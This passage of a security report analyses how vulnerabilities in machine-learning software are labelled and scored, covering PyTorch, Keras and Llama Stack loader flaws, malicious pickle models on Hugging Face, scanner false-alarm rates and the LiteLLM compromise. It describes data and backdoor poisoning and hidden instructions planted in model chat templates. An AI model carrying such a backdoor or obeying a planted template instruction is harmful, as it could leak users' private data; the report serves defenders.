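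The 44 supply-chain advisories, six times as many as for poisoning, mostly describe ordinary mistakes in packages that other people depend on. The weakness most often paired with the label was operating-system command injection (nine times), where a program passes an attacker's text to the system as a command, followed by missing authentication (six). One of the researchers' examples is a flaw in spacy-llm, a language-processing package, that let an attacker run code through a prompt template. The flaw was the developers' own mistake, which their users inherited, and nobody had tampered with the package. The label applies so widely that the 44 advisories cannot be used as a count of supply-chain attacks.

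The most common weakness in the seven advisories labelled as poisoning was CWE-502, unsafe deserialization, which appeared in four of them. An attacker who can run code through this weakness could alter a model, but the weakness is unrelated to what the model learned.

Shifat and colleagues found the same weakness, CWE-502, nine times in the sample, and paired it with supply chain five times and with poisoning four times. Each of the nine advisories could have just one of these labels, but some may have both and others neither. Either way, similar flaws ended up under both headings, as one would expect from OWASP's blurred boundary between them. Only seven advisories in total were labelled as poisoning, so a few different decisions by the annotators could change these results considerably.

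Few of the advisories involve poisoning because a GitHub advisory, like a CVE record, describes a flaw in particular versions of a package. Poisoning can appear in the database when a code flaw makes it possible, but will otherwise be missing even if it is common. The 7% therefore describes software flaws, and a team that used it as the probability of poisoning would be mistaking a lack of records for a low risk.

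The researchers found no new coding weakness specific to language models. The most common weakness in the full set was code injection, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and deserialization with 22 each. This suggests that teams can handle the code side of LLM software with their existing tools and skills. However, GitHub's records have no field showing whether a flaw involves a language model, so the researchers had to sort the packages by hand. An organisation looking for such advisories among thousands of others would have to do the same.

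Severity ratings would not narrow the list much either. The researchers' counts by package registry add up to 296, one more than the number of advisories. Of these, 59 were Critical and 133 were High, almost two-thirds of the total. In a separate breakdown, 59 advisories had no fix when the researchers collected the data. For those, a team had to remove the package, restrict it or accept the risk.

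### NIST's taxonomy

NIST also publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, whose current edition dates from March 2025. It sorts attacks by the stage of learning they target, by the attacker's goal, and by what the attacker knows and can control. The goals include making a system unavailable, making it give wrong results, and extracting private information.

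NIST's taxonomy divides poisoning more finely than either ATLAS or OWASP. Availability poisoning damages a model's performance in general. Targeted poisoning changes its answers for a few chosen inputs, and backdoor poisoning changes them whenever a trigger appears. Model poisoning alters the model directly. These distinctions help with ranking because they affect how soon the victim will notice. A general loss of accuracy is much easier to spot than a backdoor. The taxonomy has no equivalent of MITRE's maturity label and does not rank the attacks by importance.

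### A poisoned dataset and a malicious pickle file

Two invented findings show how the schemes work. In both, a payments company wants a language model that flags fraudulent messages. In the first, it downloads a public dataset of labelled messages to train the model. An attacker has changed the labels on a few hundred of them so that the trained model will treat any message containing a certain phrase as harmless. In the second, the company downloads a finished model as a pickle file. Opening the file connects the company's machine to an attacker's server, and afterwards the model works normally.

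| | Poisoned dataset | Malicious pickle file |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the attack (ATLAS) | T0020 Training Data Poisoning: Realized | T0018.002 Embed Malware: Realized |
| Publishing it (ATLAS) | T0115.000 Datasets: Demonstrated | T0115.001 Models: Realized |
| Reaching the company (ATLAS) | T0010.002 Data: Realized | T0010.003 Model: Realized |
| Taking effect (ATLAS) | T0018.000 Poison AI Model, after training: Demonstrated | T0011.000 Unsafe AI Artifacts, on loading: Realized |
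| OWASP 2026 | LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning, and LLM04 Supply Chain for the route | LLM04 Supply Chain |
| NIST | Backdoor poisoning | No close match, since the model's learned behaviour is unchanged |
| CWE | None that describes the altered labels | CWE-502, if the loader is at fault |

ATLAS gives a fuller account of each attack by separating its stages. The company could have intervened at each stage, by checking the publisher, scanning the file, or testing the trained model. OWASP's categories are quicker to apply and easier to explain to a manager, but a ticket that uses them contains much less information.

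Neither ATLAS nor OWASP records whether anyone has loaded the file, trained on the data or put the model to work, and these facts matter more than the maturity labels when the company decides what to handle first. On the labels alone, it would be right to start with the pickle file, which is Realized at every stage, while the dataset is Demonstrated at two. If an engineer has already opened the file on a machine that holds customer data, the attacker may be inside the network, and the company should respond within hours. If the file is still in quarantine, deleting it removes the threat. The dataset is harmless until training starts, so a company that has not yet used it has plenty of time. But if a model trained on it has been approving payments for six months, the dataset may be more urgent than the file.

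The CWE row depends on what the loader was supposed to do. Some loaders come with a warning that a pickle file can run code, so when one runs malicious code, it is working as documented and the company has a malware problem. Other loaders are documented as blocking dangerous instructions. If a malicious file gets past that protection, the loader has a flaw that somebody can report, score and repair.

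## A flaw in the software that loads a model: CVE-2025-32434 in PyTorch

Programs that use PyTorch usually open saved models with torch.load, a function that reads a file and rebuilds the tensors and other objects stored in it. The file contains a pickle, so opening it can run code. To prevent this, PyTorch's developers added a setting called weights_only. BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw reported in PyTorch Framework* explains that they intended it to admit only simple types of data, such as tensors, dictionaries and lists. With the setting on, torch.load should refuse a file that tries to call any function not needed to rebuild those types.

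The security researcher Ji'an Zhou found that a crafted file could run an attacker's commands even when loaded with weights_only=True, a setting that PyTorch's documentation described as safe. GitHub's *PyTorch* (2025), the official advisory, came out on 18 April 2025 and lists 38 affected releases, from 1.0.0 to 2.5.1. Version 2.6.0, which was already available by then, fixes the flaw. The flaw exposed users who had followed the safety advice. Zhou points out in the advisory that people used the setting because they knew that loading without it was dangerous.

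This is also a flaw in PyTorch because the attack works in the configuration that the documentation recommended as safe. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* tells analysts to assume whatever configuration an attack needs, unless that configuration is unreasonable, for example because it turns off a security feature or contradicts the documentation.

### The published scores

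GitHub, which issued the CVE, scored it 9.3 (Critical) under CVSS 4.0 and published the vector, a string that records the value chosen for each metric. The first five values mean that the attack comes over the network (AV:N), has low complexity (AC:L), and needs no special conditions in the target system (AT:N), no account (PR:N) and no action by another person (UI:N). The next three rate the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability on the vulnerable system as high (VC:H, VI:H and VA:H), and the last three record no effect on other systems (SC:N, SI:N and SA:N).

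NVD's *CVE-2025-32434 Detail* (2025) lists no NVD score under version 4.0. The NVD scored the flaw 9.8 under version 3.1, according to GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database. The NVD's analysts made the same assumptions as GitHub, so the half-point difference from GitHub's score comes from the different scoring methods.

The impact values are hard to dispute, because code hidden in the file runs with the user's permissions and can read, change or delete whatever the user can. The values for the attack are less certain. Somebody has to obtain the file and open it, so Attack Vector could be Local instead of Network, and User Interaction could be Required instead of None.

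In the version 3.1 equation, these two choices change only exploitability. Impact is 5.873 in every case, as it was for the hypothetical loader flaw scored earlier. Exploitability is 8.22 × Attack Vector × 0.77 × 0.85 × User Interaction, where 0.77 is the value for low attack complexity and 0.85 is the value for no privileges required.

| Attack Vector | User Interaction | Exploitability | Sum with Impact | Score |
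|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network (0.85) | None (0.85) | 3.887 | 9.760 | 9.8 Critical |
| Network (0.85) | Required (0.62) | 2.835 | 8.708 | 8.8 High |
| Local (0.55) | Required (0.62) | 1.835 | 7.708 | 7.8 High |

Each change lowers the score by a full point, and the first alone moves the flaw out of the Critical band. Version 4.0 is less sensitive to these changes. If Attack Vector is Local and User Interaction is Active, its calculator gives 8.4, which is 0.9 below the published score and also in the High band. A team that handles Critical findings first would treat the flaw differently depending on how an analyst assumed the file would be opened.

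### What the guidance says about malicious files

FIRST's guidance for malicious files supports the lower score. FIRST advises analysts to choose Network only when the vulnerable software is itself bound to the network, and Local when a user has to download or receive malicious content, however the content travelled. One example is a browser that saves a malicious office document to disk and then starts a separate program to open it. Downloading a model and opening it with torch.load is much the same, which gives a score of 7.8.

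But PyTorch is a library, code that other programs call, and FIRST has separate advice for libraries. An analyst can't know how every program will use a library, so the score should reflect the reasonable worst case. In FIRST's example, the analyst should choose Network for an image-conversion library because some programs will pass it unchecked images from strangers over the internet. Some services could likewise accept uploaded models and open them automatically, which would justify both Network and None. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) repeats both pieces of advice.

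GitHub's 9.3 is therefore defensible as a score for the library. But FIRST also asks analysts to explain such an assumption, and neither the advisory nor the description in the CVE record does so. A reader who sees only the score cannot tell that it fits an upload service much better than a researcher's laptop.

FIRST expects analysts to rescore the flaw for each product that uses the library. If a product opens only local files, Attack Vector becomes Local. If it never uses the faulty function or mode, the score is 0. A program that always calls torch.load with weights_only=False scores 0 for CVE-2025-32434 because it never relies on the broken protection. Yet it is in more danger than one that relies on it, since an attacker needs only an ordinary malicious pickle.

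Flashpoint's *Understanding CVSSv2 and CVSSv3* criticises the advice on files for treating flaws in PDF readers as local even when the attacker is remote, and for disregarding links that may open a file automatically. This criticism applies well to machine learning, where many libraries download a model by name and open it in a single call. FIRST does advise a Network rating when the vulnerable function is part of the component that receives the data, as with a flaw in a browser itself. Whether the downloading code and torch.load count as one component is a matter of judgement. Even if they do, a person still chose the model, so 8.8 seems the better score.

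The NVD's analysts have not treated user interaction consistently either. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HiddenLayer as of 02/04/2025* (2025) compares their scores with those of HiddenLayer, an AI security firm. For one flaw, the analysts changed User Interaction from None to Required because they had identified browsing, link clicking or file interaction. They left it at None for the PyTorch flaw. This may be partly because Zhou's advisory doesn't explain how the bypass works, and NIST says its analysts assume the worst case when a vendor withholds information.

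### Two flaws in Keras

Keras, another widely used machine learning library, has had similar flaws, and their scores show the same disagreement. A Keras model file is an archive that contains the weights and a configuration file. The loading function has a safe mode that is meant to stop a file from running code.

In CVE-2025-1550, an attacker edits a model's configuration file to name any Python function and its arguments, and Keras calls that function while loading the model, even in safe mode. The flaw affects versions from 3.0.0 up to, but not including, 3.8.0. According to GCVE (2025), Google scored it 7.3 under CVSS 4.0, while the NVD gave it 9.8 under version 3.1. This time Google assumed a local attack vector and active user interaction, whereas the NVD assumed a network attack vector and no user interaction.

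Google's choice of Local and Active follows FIRST's advice on files, but two other parts of its vector are harder to justify. Google required the attacker to have a low-privileged account, although FIRST says that flaws in reading files usually need no privileges. Google also recorded high impact on systems beyond the vulnerable one. In FIRST's closest example, a flaw in a PDF reader lets an attacker damage other files on the same computer, and FIRST counts no impact beyond the vulnerable system. The account requirement lowers Google's score and the wider impact raises it, so the 7.3 partly reflects two doubtful choices that offset each other. Google's score would be 8.4 with the same values as the Local and Active version of the PyTorch flaw.

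If Google had published this flaw after April 2026, when NIST stopped routinely adding its own score, users would probably have seen only the 7.3 score.

The second flaw, CVE-2025-49655, is in how Keras loads a PyTorch model wrapped inside one of its own. HiddenLayer's *Unsafe deserialization function leads to code execution when loading a Keras model* explains that Keras opened the wrapped model by calling torch.load with weights_only=False. A malicious Keras file could therefore run code through ordinary pickle instructions, even with Keras's safe mode on. Upgrading PyTorch would not have helped, because that setting switched off PyTorch's protection. The flaw affects Keras 3.11.0 to 3.11.2 and is fixed in 3.11.3.

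HiddenLayer both found the flaw in CVE-2025-49655 and issued the CVE. It rated the attack vector as Network and user interaction as None, which gives a score of 9.8. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-49655* (2025) reproduces a description saying that both local and remote files can trigger the flaw, which supports Network to some extent. But the description also says that the code runs on "an end user's system when loaded", which suggests that somebody has to load the file.

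### Llama Stack and the missing vendor score

The dispute over CVE-2024-50050 has a different cause. Llama Stack is Meta's framework for building applications on its Llama language models. Its default software for running a model used pickle to exchange messages between processes through a network socket. An attacker who could reach the socket could send a malicious pickle and run code on the server, without needing a model file or anyone to open anything. Installations that ran the model through outside services such as AWS Bedrock were not affected.

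The security firm Oligo reported the flaw to Meta on 29 September 2024, and Meta released a fix, version 0.0.41, on 10 October. Oligo's *CVE-2024-50050* says that Meta scored the flaw 6.3, while the security firm Snyk scored it 9.8 under CVSS 3.1 and 9.3 under CVSS 4.0. Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting llama-stack package, versions [,0.0.41)* (2024) rates the flaw Critical.

Meta doesn't appear to have assigned the 6.3 score. In the CVE record at GCVE (2024), Meta's own entry has no score, and the 6.3 is in a separate entry that CISA added. So the large gap in scores is between a government agency and a security firm, and the record contains no evidence that Meta played down a flaw in its own product.

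CISA's analysts agreed that the attack comes over the network and needs no user interaction. They scored it lower because they required the attacker to have a low-privileged account and rated all three kinds of impact as Low. The calculation is:

Impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.78³) = 3.373

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.835

The sum, 6.208, rounds up to 6.3. Changing the three impact values to High raises the score to 8.8, and removing the need for an account raises it to 9.8. The impact values therefore account for 2.5 of the 3.5 points between the CISA and Snyk scores.

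A low impact rating is hard to reconcile with a flaw that lets an attacker run any code, and it conflicts with CISA's own SSVC answers, which list the technical impact as total. The 9.8 is closer to what the flaw allows, but it assumes the socket is reachable from outside. Oligo says the attack depends on the socket being exposed. A server that accepts messages only from its own processes is much safer, and its owner should score the flaw with the Environmental metrics.

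The NVD has marked the record "Deferred" and has not added its own score, so it is unlikely to settle the flaw's severity soon. A team that sorts its findings by the score in the public record will see the flaw rated Medium.

### How likely attackers are to use them

CISA's SSVC answers and the EPSS forecasts produce a different order from the scores:

| Flaw | Published scores | CISA: exploitation | CISA: automatable | EPSS |
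|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, CVE-2025-32434 | 9.3 (GitHub), 9.8 (NVD) | None | Yes | 0.43%, 6 June 2026 |
| Keras, CVE-2025-1550 | 7.3 (Google), 9.8 (NVD) | Proof of concept | No | 2.6%, 26 October 2026 |
| Keras, CVE-2025-49655 | 9.8 (HiddenLayer) | Proof of concept | Yes | 0.05%, undated |
| Llama Stack, CVE-2024-50050 | 6.3 (CISA), 9.3 and 9.8 (Snyk) | None | No | 0.87%, 31 October 2026 |

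The dated EPSS figures come from GCVE's records, and the undated one comes from Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-49655*. The first Keras flaw has the highest forecast, at 2.6%, although Google scored it lower than the issuers of the other two loader flaws scored theirs. The forecast may be higher partly because the flaw's record links to a public write-up of the exploit. Even so, it means about a one in 38 chance that attackers will exploit the flaw anywhere in the world within 30 days.

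The forecasts are not strictly comparable. The PyTorch figure dates from nine days before EPSS version 5 came out, while those for the first Keras flaw and Llama Stack date from months afterwards. Llama Stack's forecast is twice PyTorch's but ranked lower among all CVEs on their respective dates, at the 59th percentile compared with the 63rd. Forecasts also change over time. CVELogic's *CVE-2025-1550* (2025) showed 9.88% for the first Keras flaw, almost four times the later figure, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) showed 1.2% for the PyTorch flaw. A team that copied either number into a ticket could now be using an old estimate.

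EPSS may also underestimate flaws in loaders. Its evidence includes attacks recorded by intrusion detectors and honeypots, which are good at detecting attacks on servers. A honeypot that waits for connections will not download and open a model, so these sensors may miss an attack through a model file. A low forecast is therefore weaker evidence of safety for PyTorch or Keras than for Llama Stack, where the attacker has to connect to a server.

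OpenCVE marks the PyTorch flaw as not listed in KEV, and GCVE's records for the first Keras flaw and the Llama Stack flaw contain no KEV entry. CISA's answer of "none" for exploitation of the PyTorch flaw deserves little weight because CISA recorded it 18 minutes after the CVE appeared and had not changed it by June 2026.

CISA's answers on automation are hard to explain. It says that attackers can automate the PyTorch attack, even though somebody normally has to open a file. It says that they can't automate the Llama Stack attack, even though Oligo describes scanning remote machines for open ports and sending a message to any that are found. It also gives opposite answers for the two Keras flaws, although both need a victim to load a malicious file. Automation is one of the four conditions that set federal repair deadlines, so these inconsistencies can affect how quickly an agency has to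 act. Teams outside government would do better to judge for themselves whether an attack can be automated.

How urgently a loader flaw needs fixing depends mostly on who chooses the files. A service that opens models uploaded by strangers should get the fix immediately, and the 9.8 severity score is accurate for it. A laboratory that downloads models from many publishers comes next. A company that opens only models it trained itself can wait for its normal update cycle, provided that outsiders can't replace the stored files. For Llama Stack, the urgency depends instead on whether outsiders can reach the socket.

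### What an upgrade fixes

PyTorch 2.6.0 blocks this bypass of weights_only=True. Upgrading protects a program against every malicious file that uses the flaw, including files that nobody has discovered yet, whereas a scanner has to recognise each file. Loader flaws are worth dealing with early mainly because the fix is easy and the same for everyone, and a team can confirm the installed version in minutes.

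However, the fix doesn't reach all users at once. Linux distributions often keep an old version of a library for years. Debian's *CVE-2025-32434* lists the PyTorch 1.13.1 package in the bookworm release as vulnerable, while the newer trixie release has the fixed 2.6.0. A program may also include its own copy of PyTorch, or run in a container image that nobody has rebuilt since the advisory, so upgrading PyTorch on the main system may leave vulnerable copies in use.

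Upgrading PyTorch also won't remove anything an attacker installed through a malicious file that has already run. A team that finds an old version on an important machine should therefore install the update and check which outside models the machine has opened.

The fix also doesn't protect programs that turn weights_only off, as Keras did in versions 3.11.0 to 3.11.2. Searching an organisation's own code for weights_only=False may find more serious problems than the CVE, and vulnerability scanners that compare version numbers won't report them. Some old models won't load with weights_only on because they contain objects that it doesn't allow. Converting them to safetensors removes the need for pickle, but somebody has to open each original file once, preferably on an isolated machine without stored passwords or network access.

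Even a perfect loader would accept a harmful model whose file contains only tensors, because weights_only is meant to allow tensors. Upgrading from PyTorch 2.5.1 to 2.6.0 therefore does not block a model with a backdoor in its weights or one trained on poisoned data.

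## Malicious model files on Hugging Face

Malicious pickle files work without a flaw in PyTorch or Keras, so no update will stop them. Users have to avoid these files, and on Hugging Face, the largest public model hub, they depend partly on warnings from automatic scanners.

### How the hub scans uploads

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the company runs the antivirus program ClamAV on every file each time somebody commits a change to a repository, the folder that holds a model or dataset. A second scanner reads the instructions in pickle files without running them, lists the functions and classes that each file would import, and highlights any that look suspicious. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that this check is "not 100% foolproof" and says that the company maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports as best it can.

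Several security firms have since added their own scan results, including Protect AI in October 2024 and JFrog in March 2025. VirusTotal (2025) announced in October 2025 that its findings would appear on the hub's file pages. ClamAV did not originally cover pickle attacks, but its developer, Cisco, has added detection for common model formats.

The hub combines these results into one label, which is the most severe one that any scanner assigns. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) found this by uploading test files with Hugging Face's permission, as described in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. Unsafe means that at least one scanner flagged something as dangerous. The middle level, shown as Suspicious or Caution depending on the scanner, usually means that a file could run code or contains something unusual. Safe means only that no scanner flagged the file,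 so a file can get this label even if none of the scanners supports its format.

A file may also have no label because its scan is pending, is still running or has failed. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found that 685 of 9,544 pickle-based files in popular repositories (about 7%) had no valid scan result. All 685 turned out to be harmless, but users could not have known that from the hub.

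People may read more into the labels than this. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had shared or loaded models, and 39 said using a hub with scanners would make them more comfortable loading a model. The warnings appear on a web page that many users never visit. When the hub still relied mainly on its own pickle scanner, Protect AI noted that a program that downloaded and loaded a flagged model received no warning.

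### What the large scans counted

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* gives the largest count. By 1 April 2025, the firm had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and recorded 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. If each repository holds one model, about 3.7% of models had at least one issue. But Protect AI treats any ability to run code as unsafe, whatever its purpose, so most of these models could be harmless.

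A month earlier, JFrog (2025) had reviewed every model that the hub's pickle scanning marked Unsafe, and judged more than 96% of the warnings false. It blamed many of them on getattr, a standard Python function that looks up part of an object by name. Attackers can use getattr to reach a dangerous function, but ordinary object-detection files also use it to rebuild the model. JFrog also counted more than 28,000 models marked Suspicious, including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month. JFrog did not publish how many Unsafe models it reviewed, and it was promoting its own scanner.

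In an academic study, Qin and colleagues found much the same problem in newer files. They looked at repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 that had more than 1,000 downloads a month. Of the 8,859 pickle files with a scan result, the hub labelled 5,840 Safe, 2,998 Caution and 21 Unsafe. The researchers inspected all 21 Unsafe files by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were versions of YOLO, a popular family of object-detection models, and had triggered the warning by using getattr. The researchers did not report inspecting the 2,998 Caution files, about a third of the total.

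In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) ran newly uploaded models in isolation and recorded what each one did to the computer, whereas the studies above began with warnings or popular models. Between 25 March and 5 May 2026, they collected 105,000 models from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, or about one in 2,600 of those they scanned there. They kept scanning Hugging Face until 19 August and found 105 more among another 224,164 models, a slightly higher rate.

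Even these figures overstate the number of attacks. Ali and Case identified only two of the 41 as real-world malware, and most of the others have names that mark them as security tests. Two in 105,000 is about one in 50,000. The true number may be somewhat higher, because their method only catches code that does something harmful while they are watching.

When Ali and Case examined 41 malicious files, Hugging Face's malware scanner had fully flagged only six. Many of these files were built to get past scanners, so the scanner probably does better against ordinary malware.

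### How many alerts are real

To measure how much work a reviewer would face, Ali and Case also ran four widely available scanners on 10,000 of the Hugging Face models. The combined results flagged 565 models, and manual inspection confirmed eight as malicious.

| Review | Flagged items examined | Malicious | True cases per 100 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog, March 2025 | All models marked Unsafe by pickle scanning (number not published) | Under 4% | Fewer than 4 |
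| Ali and Case, 2026 | 565 | 8 | 1.4 |
| Qin and colleagues, 2026 | 21 | 0 | 0 |

The three results are compatible. If 4% of Unsafe files were malicious, a random sample of 21 would contain no malicious files about 42% of the time. Qin and colleagues also studied only popular repositories, where malicious files may be rarer.

At Ali and Case's rate, a reviewer would find an average of one or two malicious models per hundred alerts, and about a quarter of batches of a hundred would contain none. If each alert took 20 minutes to check, the 565 alerts would take 188 hours, or nearly 24 hours per malicious model.

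The scanners are not necessarily bad at telling files apart. Malicious files are so rare that even a low error rate on harmless ones produces far more false alerts than true ones. If p is the share of files that are malicious, r the share of malicious files that a scanner flags, and f the share of harmless files that it flags, then

True cases per 100 alerts = 100 × p × r / [p × r + (1 − p) × f]

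In a test on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models, PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, flagged 79 of the malicious models and 16 of the harmless ones. So r was 0.94, f was 0.063, and 83% of alerts were correct. But a quarter of the models in the test set were malicious. Of the 10,000 models that Ali and Case checked, eight were known to be malicious, so p is 0.0008. At that rate, with the same r and f, only 1.2% of alerts would be correct.

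Qin and colleagues developed a better scanner, which examines how a file uses each import. In their tests, it caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless ones. At the same base rate, only about 10 in every 100 of its alerts would be true.

An alert is still useful evidence, because in Ali and Case's sample it raised the chance that a model was malicious from 0.08% to 1.4%, about eighteenfold. It should prompt a closer look at the file, but not a full emergency response unless there is other evidence of malice, such as an unexpected network connection from the machine that loaded the file.

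### Code that can run and code that does harm

Many false alerts come from a disagreement about what a scanner should detect. In *Beyond F1*, Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether a file can run code from whether that code is malicious. They built synthetic test files and grouped close variants, which gave 70 malicious groups and 65 harmless ones. The scanner ModelAudit flagged all the malicious groups but also 60 of the harmless ones. These rates would not hold on Hugging Face, because the researchers deliberately included harmless files with custom code. They counted the 60 warnings as errors but noted that such warnings can still be relevant to security.

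The better definition depends on the decision. A company that is choosing a model can reasonably reject any file that could run code, particularly if the same weights are available in safetensors. It doesn't need to prove malice, and a false alert does it little harm. But if the company has already loaded the file, it needs to know what the code did to decide whether it has to rebuild the machine and replace its passwords.

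False alerts are a bigger problem for publishers. In the Hugging Face forum post *Unsafe classification and false-positive*, the owners of a model that predicts the severity of software vulnerabilities said some of their repositories carried an unsafe warning. They were fairly sure the warning was wrong and asked how to report it.

### How severe is one malicious file?

CVSS rates flaws in products, so a malicious file has no official severity score. Some scanner vendors use their own scales. HiddenLayer's *Model Scanner Detection Categories and Severity Levels* rates arbitrary code execution as Critical, network requests as High and denial of service as Medium. It rates a malicious program stored among the weights, where nothing runs it automatically, as Low. The scale rates types of finding, so a rating can be wrong for a particular file. For example, it rates "suspicious functions" such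 as getattr as High, although the documentation acknowledges that they are not malicious in themselves. A team that sorted its alerts by this scale would put many harmless getattr warnings near the top.

The code's behaviour is a better guide to severity. JFrog describes a model that opens the Windows calculator, a traditional way to prove that a file can run commands. This would be Critical on HiddenLayer's scale, though it does no damage. Of the 84 malicious models in the test set, Ali and Case found 23 that ran without doing anything harmful, and 16 of those only printed text. The two pieces of real malware they found in the spring were much worse. One opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker type commands on the victim's machine. The other collected system details, including environment variables, and sent them to outside servers.

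The same file can also cause very different harm on different machines. Both of those attacks needed an outgoing connection, so they would have failed on a machine without internet access. Some code in the test set worked only on Windows or needed a package that was not installed. Harm also depends on when the code runs, and of the 41 malicious models, 22 ran their code on loading and 19 only when somebody used the model. Some files are rarely opened. Mend.io's *Hugging Face Unsafe Models*, which explains how that security company chooses flagged models to investigate, gives weight to warnings about files other than training_args.bin, because the standard loading process does not open that file.

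The credentials an attacker can reach from a machine often matter more than the machine. Keys to cloud accounts are often kept in environment variables, and one of the malicious models that Ali and Case found later in the summer searched the user's command history for passwords. If a temporary machine stores no keys, its owner can delete everything and start again, but keys stolen from a server that publishes a company's software could let the attacker tamper with every later release. The company would have to cancel those keys at once, without waiting to finish examining the file, because they keep working after the file is deleted.

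### What download counts show

Download counts are the obvious way to estimate how many people a malicious file has reached, and Mend.io uses them to decide what to investigate. Ali and Case's figures show how poorly they track danger:

| Model | What its code did | Age when detected | Downloads by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of concept | Ran commands and opened a network connection | 13 days | 192 |
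| Malware disguised as a small language model | Started command shells | Under 1 hour | 126 |
| Malware with a reverse shell | Gave an attacker control of the machine | 3 days | 108 |
| Malware that stole data | Sent system details to outside servers | 3 days | 0 |

Ranking by downloads would put the proof of concept first and the data theft last. The download count also depends on how soon somebody detects the file. Of the 41 models detected in the spring, 35 had no downloads when Ali and Case found them, perhaps only because they were found early.

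Download counts can exceed the number of victims. Security scanners and mirror sites download models automatically, and a person may download a file several times or never open it. It seems unlikely that 126 people chose an unknown model within an hour of its appearance, so automated systems probably made many of those downloads. Attackers can also inflate the counts to make a model look trustworthy.

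Download counts are most useful to the hub, which has to decide which suspicious repositories to examine first. An individual organisation should check its own records instead, because its exposure depends on whether it has loaded the file, not on how many others have downloaded it. The organisation also can't assume that the hub has removed a known malicious file. Hugging Face took down the reverse-shell model within two days of Ali and Case's report, but 29 of the 41 models, including the one that stole data, were still online in September 2026.

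### Can a malicious model receive a CVE?

The CVE Program defines a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that somebody can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. A model designed to steal passwords has no such weakness, since it does what its author intended. On this reading it is malware, and malware does not normally get a CVE. Antivirus firms identify it by its contents, and the hub removes it.

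Digregorio and colleagues found six new flaws in two libraries that open model files, Keras and Skops (which is used to share models made with the scikit-learn toolkit). All six received CVEs because a crafted file could run code despite the protections in place. Keras did not apply its safe-mode setting to an older file format, and this flaw almost went without a CVE because Google's security team first marked the report "Won't Fix (Infeasible)", saying that it no longer regarded safe mode as a security boundary. Keras's developers disagreed and fixed the flaw, which became CVE-2025-9905.

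Google's team gave a general reason for its position: "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code—models are code." If so, a malicious model doesn't need a CVE any more than a malicious program does. There is also a practical argument that most of the malicious uploads Ali and Case found had no recorded downloads, and a permanent record for each would add to a register that already has more entries than its analysts can process.

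The case for a CVE is stronger when attackers tamper with a legitimate model, because it has a known publisher, identifiable bad versions and users who need a warning. The CVE Program has accepted this kind of compromise in ordinary software, listing a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, as CVE-2024-3094 in 2024. An entry for a well-known model whose weights an attacker had replaced could likewise name the affected versions and the clean one. The definition of a vulnerability also covers conditions that violate an "explicit or implicit security policy", which gives numbering authorities some room to include tampered models.

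Harmful behaviour that a model has learned fits the CVE register as badly as a poisoned dataset does. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and vendors handle vulnerability reports, published a broader kind of warning in 2020. In vulnerability note VU#425163, it warned that attackers can craft inputs that fool classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard training method. The note showed that a public warning can cover a weakness in machine learning itself, but it applied to a whole class of models, so users could not look up whether a particular download was affected.

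For now, it is most sensible to expect a CVE for a faulty loader, to regard one as possible for a compromised release of a legitimate model, and not to wait for one when a file was malicious from the start. In the last case, a security team should record the repository, the exact version and the file's cryptographic hash, a short code computed from its contents. The team can then use the hash to search its own machines for copies, including renamed ones.

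### Altered prompt templates

Altered prompt templates, which MITRE added to ATLAS in July 2026, are a borderline case. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) explains that changing the template in a GGUF file requires only ordinary file-editing tools, so an attacker could add a hidden instruction to a popular model and publish the copy with its weights unchanged.

The platform may not consider a hidden instruction in a template a vulnerability, because the format is meant to carry templates, the software is meant to follow them, and publishers need different ones for different models. Blocking every template that adds text would also break legitimate models, since many include standard instructions. But users expect a template to format their messages, not work against them, so a hidden instruction arguably violates an implicit security policy. The case is much simpler if a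 template escapes its restrictions and runs commands on the computer, because the software has then failed to contain it and can receive a CVE like any other loader.

As with other harmful output, the damage from a hidden instruction depends on what the model is allowed to do. For example, an agent that can read email and send messages might leak private documents.

Altered templates are much easier to inspect than altered weights, because a template is readable text that a program can quickly compare with the original publisher's version. An organisation that downloads converted copies of models from third parties can run this comparison on every file, without waiting for a scanner alert.

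## A trusted release turned malicious: the LiteLLM compromise

Comparing a file with the publisher's own version does not help if an attacker has taken over the publisher's account. This happened in March 2026 to LiteLLM, a Python library that lets a program use language models from many providers through one interface. LiteLLM is usually installed 15 to 20 million times a week, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). For part of 24 March, anyone who downloaded the newest version received malware that stole passwords and access keys. The attackers changed ordinary code rather than a model, so the case belongs under AI Software (T0010.001) in ATLAS.

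### From Trivy to LiteLLM

The attack began with Trivy, a free security scanner that many projects run automatically when they build software. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated jobs in late February and stole an access token, which works like a password for programs. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but some old ones still worked. CVE's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised* (2026) adds that the replacement took several days, during which the attackers could have used a working token to steal the new credentials.

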